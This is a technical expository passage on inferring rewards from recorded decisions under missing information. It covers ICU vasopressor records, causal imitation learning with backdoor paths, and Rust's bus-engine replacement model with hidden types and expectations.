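The rise from 63% to 89% is less impressive than it looks because the learner fits each stay's coefficients to the same treatments they are supposed to explain. With 30 kernels and four actions, each stay has 120 coefficients, about twice the average number of decisions in a stay, though the penalty keeps many of them near zero. Benac and colleagues compare their result with matches of 50–60% for earlier methods on the same task, but the 89% doesn't measure how well the model would predict treatment for a new patient. With no adjustment for that patient, the model would have to rely on the shared reward, which matches only 63% of decisions.

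### Missing facts, mistakes and habits

When the researchers removed clinical variables and changed nothing else, the adjustment rose from 5.6 to 13.7, so the removal caused the increase. Nobody knows what caused the original 5.6. Benac and colleagues suggest that the database lacks bedside assessments and other facts about individual patients, but this explanation depends on their assumption that the clinicians were near-optimal.

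Suppose that blood pressure doesn't matter in the example, B is better for everyone, and each doctor picks A by mistake a quarter of the time. Or suppose that a quarter of the doctors learned to use A in training and give it to everyone. If the database doesn't identify the doctors, it looks the same in both cases as it did when the doctors were always right, and the average adjustment is still 2.4.

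Longer episodes provide some evidence against random mistakes, since scattered mistakes need many separate adjustments, while a lasting fact about the patient may need only one or two. But a doctor's habit can last just as long. The simulations don't help distinguish a habit from a hidden fact, because the researchers hid something from the learner in every one and never measured the adjustment for a careless demonstrator with complete records.

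Doctors do differ a great deal. *Inter-anesthesiologist Practice Variation in Vasopressor Administration for Intraoperative Hypotension* (George, Van Rompaey and Noel, 2026) examined 2,146 episodes of low blood pressure during surgery at a Belgian hospital. After adjustment for the patient's age, health and medication, the type of surgery and other factors, the probability of a recorded vasopressor dose ranged from 3.7% to 52.2% across 20 anaesthetists. The extremes partly reflect small numbers, but even without adjustment, two anaesthetists with about 200 episodes each gave the drug in 14% and 55% of their episodes. Some of this variation may still come from missing information, because the analysis didn't account for how far the pressure had fallen, and doctors entered the doses by hand.

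Written cases avoid that problem because the clinicians know nothing about the patients that the researchers don't. Gad, Elgazar and Laudanski (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, gave 83 clinicians the same two descriptions of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians chose treatments for each of seven days. Some combined early treatment with vasopressors, some kept to fluids and antibiotics, and others escalated quickly. The respondents were a small share of the 1,078 people invited, so the sizes of these groups may not be typical.

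Clinicians may also choose differently because neither treatment is clearly better. In *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,563 patients to receive either early vasopressors or more fluid first. Within 90 days, 14.0% of the early vasopressor group had died before returning home, compared with 14.9% of the others. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and Howe (2026) describe a later trial that also found no advantage for either approach. Both groups in that trial spent a median of 76 of the 90 days alive and out of hospital, according to *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* on the medical blog St Emlyn's.

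Some patients may do better with one of two treatments even when the average results are equal. But suppose the treatments are equally good for everyone and doctors choose between them at random. No relevant fact is missing and no doctor has made a mistake, yet giving every recorded choice a probability of 95% takes an average adjustment of 2.9, more than the 2.4 in the original example.

*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) makes the opposite assumption. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the standard most clinicians follow in treating low blood pressure and sepsis, then flags departures as suboptimal. In the records of treatments A and B, this approach would flag the patients with low pressure, even though all of them received the right treatment.

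*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proves that records of circumstances, actions and outcomes can't by themselves show whether people used private information well. For example, if patients recover equally often after treatments A and B, the doctors may have matched treatments to patients, or the treatments may work equally well for everyone. The study therefore also used the advisers' written notes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives a statistical test for systematic mistakes by decision makers such as doctors and judges, but the test requires assumptions beyond the data.

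The explanation affects how we should use the database. Benac and colleagues recommend caution about using records to evaluate new treatment policies when the adjustments are large. This is good advice if doctors acted on facts about their patients that the records omit, because the patients who received A would then differ from those who received B in ways that affect recovery. If the differences come from doctors' habits, and patients don't choose their doctors, the two groups are alike and can be compared fairly. Recording which doctor made each decision would help distinguish these cases. If every doctor gives A to about a quarter of their patients, differences in habit can't explain the data.

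### Seeing an action and choosing it

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a learner with missing information can still find a policy at least as good as the demonstrator's, rather than how much information is missing. Their method needs a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The graph includes hidden causes, but the learner doesn't have to know their values.

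Their main example shows how an ordinary learner can fail. A driver should accelerate if and only if a horn sounds, and always acts correctly. A drone films the driver's action and the surrounding traffic but records no sound. The traffic depends on both the horn and the wind, so seeing the traffic alone reveals nothing about whether the horn sounded. In the recordings, accelerating and not accelerating both earn the full reward of 1 in every kind of traffic, so the learner rates the two actions equally. Any policy it then picks is right only half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5.

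The recordings mislead the learner because the driver's action was correlated with the horn, while the learner's action won't be. In a causal graph, this problem appears as a *backdoor path*, which connects the action to the reward and begins with an arrow pointing into the action. The learner needs a set of recorded variables that blocks every such path. Taking a common cause into account blocks a path that runs through it, whereas a common effect blocks the path unless the learner takes it into account.

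In the horn example, ignoring the traffic leaves one backdoor path open, and using the traffic opens another. The blood-pressure example has no solution either, because blood pressure affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the database contains nothing that could block that path. Giving everyone B is right for 75% of patients, and no policy based on those records can do better. But if the doctors had relied entirely on a nurse's label of "low" or "high", and the database included that label, the learner could use it to block the path.

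### A blood test that the learner should ignore

Sometimes the graph shows that the learner has to use less information. In a simplified medical version of one of Ruan and colleagues' simulations, half of the patients had a fever last night. Doctors give a drug to exactly those patients, but nobody records the fever. Independently of the fever, half of the patients have strong immunity and recover without the drug. The drug cures everyone who takes it. The database includes a blood marker that is positive only in patients with both fever and strong immunity.

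| Patients (a quarter in each row) | Marker | Drug | Recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, strong immunity | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| Fever, weak immunity | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| No fever, strong immunity | Negative | No | Yes |
| No fever, weak immunity | Negative | No | No |

When the doctors decide who gets the drug, 75% of patients recover. A learner that copies how often they gave it for each marker result treats all the marker-positive patients and a random third of the others, and only 67% recover. The learner wastes some of the drug on marker-negative patients with strong immunity, whom the doctors never treated.

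A learner that ignores the marker gives the drug to a random half of all patients, and 75% recover, the same share as under the doctors. The marker is a common effect of fever and immunity, so the backdoor path from the drug through fever, the marker and immunity to recovery stays closed unless the learner uses the marker.

Inverse reinforcement learning can do better than the doctors here, but copying them can't. With the path closed, the records correctly show that the drug raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 100%, so a learner that knows recovery is good will give the drug to everyone.

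Ruan and colleagues turn this into a general method. They prove that, with a suitable set of variables and no unnecessary ones, the learner can calculate how often each combination of actions x and variables z would occur under any new policy π. It then solves

min over π, max over r, of Σ r(x, z) [ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z)]

where ρ is how often each combination occurs in the recordings and ρ_π how often it would occur under π. The inner step finds the reward r that most favours the demonstrator over the learner, and the outer step finds the policy that does best against it. If the result is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward it considered. Existing algorithms can solve this problem once the graph has determined which counts to use.

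The learner can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect without blocking every backdoor path. Suppose a drug affects survival only by changing a recorded blood value, and a hidden illness influences both the doctor's choice and survival but not how the blood value responds. The learner can then estimate how the drug changes the blood value and how the blood value affects survival, and combine the two estimates. This is called the *frontdoor* case. Ruan and colleagues prove that their method extends to every graph in which the learner could work out the effect of a new policy if the reward had been recorded.

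### Results when the graph is known

Ruan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and with "causal copying", which uses the graph to choose variables but then only imitates. They repeated each test 100 times. The scores are average true rewards.

| Test | Demonstrator | Ordinary method | Causal copying | Causal inverse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
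| Simulation behind the drug example | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Frontdoor | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Motorway, with a hint about the reward | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Motorway, without the hint | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The last two rows show that the causal method beats the demonstrator only when it is given the hint that the reward rises with the speeds of its own car and the car in front. Without the hint, it matches the demonstrator, which is still better than the ordinary method does. The speeds and accelerations came from drone recordings of real motorway traffic, but Ruan and colleagues invented the hidden variable and the reward. The test therefore shows that the method works when its graph is correct, but it doesn't show whether real drivers fit the graph.

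The recordings don't fully determine the causal graph. Ruan and colleagues describe two models that generate identical recordings. In one, the learner can match the demonstrator's results by choosing each action as often as the demonstrator did, but in the other, no policy available to the learner matches them. Causal discovery algorithms can narrow down the possible graphs, but someone still has to judge whether a hidden cause affects both the action and the reward. In intensive care, a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks probably reflects facts that affect both treatment and survival. A graph that includes those facts may therefore show that the learner can't be sure of matching the doctors.

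Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, also by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, deals with cases where the full causal structure is not available. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) note that the earlier causal algorithms suit short tasks with few variables. Their own algorithms did much better on long tasks and sometimes surpassed the demonstrator, while methods that ignored the causal structure learned nothing useful. The new algorithms still use the causal graph to choose which variables the policy may depend on. Economists more often assume a probability distribution for facts missing from their data.

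## Bus engine replacement and states the economist cannot see

The standard example is Rust's (1987) *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used ten years of records of when Zurcher replaced engines to infer how much Zurcher thought it cost to keep an old one running.

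Economists call such models *dynamic discrete choice* because a person chooses repeatedly among a few options and considers the later consequences. Rawat and Rust explain that this field and inverse reinforcement learning address the same problem for different purposes. Inverse reinforcement learning is mostly used to train machines, whereas economists want to predict how people would respond to something new. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data can't show what a large tax cut would do.

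### A choice that only looks random

Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine and pay running costs that rise with its mileage, or replace it and start again from zero. Zurcher replaced some engines after about 82,000 miles and others after about 387,000. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage.

Rust assumes that Zurcher saw more than the records contain. An analyst could instead add random errors to the rule, but Rust objects that this is inconsistent, because the analyst would derive the rule by assuming that Zurcher makes the best choice and then explain the data by assuming that he randomly departs from it. In Rust's model, Zurcher observes a *shock*, ε(a), each month for each option a. A very low shock for keeping the engine could mean that a component has failed, while a high one could mean that the driver says the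 bus is running smoothly. A low shock for replacing the engine could mean that every service bay is occupied.

Zurcher picks the option a with the higher Q(s, a) + ε(a), where s is the mileage and ε(a) reflects factors that he sees but the analyst doesn't. He may therefore keep one engine and replace another with the same mileage, even though he never chooses at random.

To calculate how often he does each, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the shocks. Rust uses independent draws from an *extreme-value distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail:

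P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z/σ))

A constant, left out here, shifts the average to zero. σ sets how widely the shocks vary. The difference between two such shocks is below z with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z/σ)). Zurcher replaces the engine when the shock for keeping it exceeds the shock for replacing it by less than Q(s, replace) − Q(s, keep), so

P(replace | s) = exp(Q(s, replace)/σ) / [exp(Q(s, replace)/σ) + exp(Q(s, keep)/σ)]

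This is the Boltzmann formula with α = 1/σ. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each.

The shocks also affect the Q-values, because Zurcher knows that he will see new ones next month:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/σ)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over next actions. With σ = 1, the logarithm is the softened maximum used in the maximum causal entropy method, so both models predict the same behaviour. The maximum causal entropy method derives the formula by adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward. In Rust's model, this bonus is the average shock that Zurcher gains by choosing the better option each month. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method differs slightly, because its Q\* values leave out the benefit of seeing future shocks.

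### Shocks that don't last

Rust also needs to assume *conditional independence*. A shock can affect future mileage only by changing Zurcher's decision, and once we know this month's mileage, last month's shock does not help predict this month's shock. A bus with a faulty component this month is therefore no more likely to have one next month than any other bus with the same mileage then.

Rust admits that this is a strong assumption, but it makes the calculation possible because the analyst needs Q-values only for each mileage, not for every combination of mileage and shocks. Rust divided mileage into 90 bands and solved the decision process in about a minute on an IBM personal computer. He found the costs using the same loop of guessing, solving and comparing as most inverse reinforcement learning methods.

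### What the decisions implied

Choices alone reveal costs only relative to the size of the shocks. Rust converted these relative costs into dollars using the company's figures for what a replacement engine cost.

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| Estimated rise in monthly running costs per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

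According to these estimates, Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines earlier, even though those engines cost more to replace, because he thought the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast as the older buses'. At 300,000 miles, a newer bus would cost $225 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. The shocks are much larger. For the newer buses, σ is about $810, so each shock has a standard deviation of about $1,040.

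It therefore matters whether the shocks are real. For the 1975 buses, the fitted probability of replacement levels off at about 7% a month at very high mileage. With σ at about $746, keeping such an engine is worth about $1,930 more than replacing it, judged by mileage alone. If the replacements are mistakes, a computer that kept every engine for a month would do better than Zurcher by an average of $135 per bus. If he is responding to failed components and empty service bays, his decisions that month are worth an average of $54 more per bus than keeping every engine. The records fit both explanations equally well.

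Rust could not estimate the discount factor precisely, so he compared a monthly factor of 0.9999 with a factor of zero, which would mean that Zurcher ignored the future. The 0.9999 factor fitted the data better (p = 0.0035 for all the buses together). With a factor of zero, Zurcher's decisions would imply that a newer bus's running costs rise by about $126 per 5,000 miles, more than thirty times the estimate with 0.9999. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in the processed data and got essentially the same p-values. But Rust could distinguish the two factors only because he restricted the shape of the cost function. When he let running costs be any function of mileage, both factors fitted equally well.

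Few engines passed 300,000 miles, so the data also didn't show how the probability of replacement behaves beyond that point. Rust showed Zurcher several fitted curves, and Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8%. The distribution of the shocks is harder to ask about. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, developed a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution, and their experiments with the bus model showed that the usual assumption can affect the results.

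### When sturdy engines survive

Rust tested conditional independence by adding last month's decision to the model. If the assumption holds, that decision should not help predict this month's. It did not clearly help for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but it did for the newer buses (p = 0.004). Rust suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the cause.

Such differences can seriously distort the inferred costs. Suppose half the buses have a sturdy engine model and half have a fragile one. Replacement engines are always the same model as the original, and the records don't include the model. The manager makes one decision every 100,000 miles and, to keep the arithmetic simple, ignores the future. With σ = 1, the cost of keeping either model rises by 1 every 100,000 miles, and a sturdy engine costs 3 less to keep than a fragile one at the same mileage.

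| Mileage | Sturdy share of engines still running | Replacement probability, fragile | Replacement probability, sturdy | Replacement probability, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| 200,000 | 66% | 73% | 12% | 33% |
| 300,000 | 86% | 88% | 27% | 35% |

The manager becomes much more willing to replace either engine model as its mileage rises. But most fragile engines are gone by 300,000 miles, so the overall probability of replacement barely increases. An analyst who assumes that all engines are alike infers that another 100,000 miles adds only about 0.19 to the cost of keeping an engine, a fifth of the true figure. Recording more buses would not correct this error, because most of their fragile engines would also be gone by then.

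### Estimating the hidden types

Benac and colleagues gave every hospital stay its own adjustment to the reward. Economists more often assume a few hidden types. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, estimate them with expectation-maximisation, which Bogert and colleagues used to fill in a patroller's hidden steps. For two types of bus, the method works like this:

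1. Guess the share of each type, its costs and its replacement probability at each mileage.
2. For each bus, multiply the probabilities of all its recorded decisions under each type. Weight the results by the types' shares to get the probability that the bus belongs to each type.
3. Average these probabilities over all buses to update the shares. Then recalculate each type's replacement probabilities from the data, counting each bus in proportion to its probability of being that type.
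4. Find the costs that best explain the decisions, using the same weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

In the example with the two engine models, if the manager replaced a bus's first engine at 100,000 miles, the bus has a 91% probability of being fragile. Step 3 counts it as 0.91 of a fragile bus and 0.09 of a sturdy one.

Step 4 would normally require solving the decision process for each type and each guess at the costs. An earlier version of the work, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2007), explains how to avoid this. Replacing an engine resets its mileage, so the future after a replacement is the same whatever the old mileage was. A state is then worth more than replacing the engine there by exactly −ln p, where p is the probability of replacement in that state. With σ = 1, the log odds of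 keeping an engine of type k with mileage x are

u(x, k) − γ Σ [T(x′ | x, keep) − T(x′ | x, replace)] ln p(x′, k)

Here u is the immediate reward for keeping the engine instead of replacing it, and the sum runs over next month's possible mileages. The analyst can take every p from step 3, so they only need to estimate the costs in u.

In the lecture notes *Dynamic Structural Econometrics*, Barkley tests the method on 1,000 simulated buses over 40 periods. The estimated effect of a unit of mileage on the reward for keeping an engine was −0.148, compared with a true value of −0.15. The estimated share of the first type was 42%, compared with a true share of 40%. The whole calculation took 76 seconds.

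Real records often begin when the engines are already old, a difficulty Barkley's test avoided by giving the buses random starting mileages. In the example above, an engine first recorded at 300,000 miles has an 86% probability of being sturdy, so starting from the overall share of 50% would be wrong. Arcidiacono and Miller's *Supplement* (2011) therefore lets the initial probability of each type depend on the first recorded mileage.

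Types can also change over time, for example when demand in a market rises or falls. The analyst then has to sum over every possible sequence of types. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) covers only the simpler case where each market's type stays fixed.

### Which records reveal the types

Detecting hidden types requires repeated decisions about the same bus. With only one decision per bus, two types at a given mileage look the same as one type with the average replacement probability. In the example, if the manager replaced a bus's first engine at 100,000 miles, the probability that he replaces its next engine at that mileage is 46%. If he kept the first engine at that point, the probability is 20%. If all buses were alike, both figures would be 27%.

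With two types, there are three unknowns at each mileage: the two replacement probabilities and the share of one type. Three decisions per bus at that mileage are enough to find all three, provided the types never change. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) study the general problem in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*. Bunting (2022) writes in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* that mixture methods typically need restrictions on which types can exist and a mathematical condition that is hard to verify. Bunting gives alternative conditions that allow a continuous range of types and don't require long records.

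An analyst can sometimes infer the effect of mileage without knowing the types. For example, in one history of three decisions, the manager keeps an engine at 100,000 miles, replaces it at 200,000 and keeps the next one at 100,000. In a second history of three decisions, he replaces an engine at 100,000 miles and keeps the next one at both 100,000 and 200,000. The first history is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second for both fragile and sturdy buses. The logarithm of this ratio is 1, the true effect of 100,000 miles.

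*Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) extends this idea to people who consider the future. It finds comparisons in which the hidden type drops out of both the immediate reward and the expected value of future rewards. The analyst can then use the frequencies of whole histories to estimate how common each type is, though this step again needs assumptions about the possible types.

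### What the manager expected

An analyst who knows every bus's type still has to know what Zurcher expected to happen. Rust assumes that Zurcher knew how quickly buses accumulate mileage. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. For the newer buses, the records imply that from one month to the next a bus has a 30% chance of staying in the same 5,000-mile band, a 69% chance of moving up one band and a 1% chance of moving up two.

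Suppose a new engine costs $9,499 and saves the same amount every month until the company sells the bus. If we ignore discounting, a manager who expects to keep the bus for 60 months will replace the engine once the saving reaches $158 a month. If the records show that the company sells such buses after 40 months, an analyst who assumes rational expectations will infer a saving of $237 a month. Because the manager is wrong about when the bus will be sold, the analyst overestimates how expensive he thinks old engines are to run, much as the swapped buttons made a player seem to want the wrong goal.

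Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption. With 90 mileage bands and two options, Zurcher's behaviour consists of 90 replacement probabilities. Unrestricted beliefs about next month's mileage would add 16,020 unknown numbers to the unknown rewards. Assuming rational expectations removes these 16,020 unknowns, because the analyst can then estimate them from the odometer readings. That still leaves 180 rewards, one for each option in each band, so the analyst must also know the reward for one option in every band. In the model of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up the series to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while its rewards and predictions are wrong.

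When the reward is known, an analyst can drop the assumption of rational expectations and infer beliefs, as Reddy and colleagues did with the lunar lander. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers care only about winning the game. They inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from where the players aimed their serves, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' poor choices. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

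Another option is to ask people what they expect. If the manager says he expects to keep the bus for 60 months, the analyst can use that figure instead of 40 and infer the right saving. In *Using Subjective Expectations Data to Allow for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Hotz-Miller Estimation Strategies*, Zheng and Pantano (2012) propose that survey answers may also help with hidden types. A manager who knows an engine is sturdy can report how likely he is to replace it next year, which the analyst would otherwise have to estimate separately for each type. This works only if people can state their expectations accurately and act on them.

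Some predictions don't require a unique reward. Rust used his model to forecast how many engines Zurcher would replace at different prices, although the price had hardly varied in his data. If the model has Zurcher's beliefs and discount factor right, all rewards that differ only by potential shaping give the same forecast, because a price rise changes each of them by the same amount. These rewards can give different forecasts if the company moves its buses to longer routes, because mileage then accumulates faster and the shaping terms no longer cancel.
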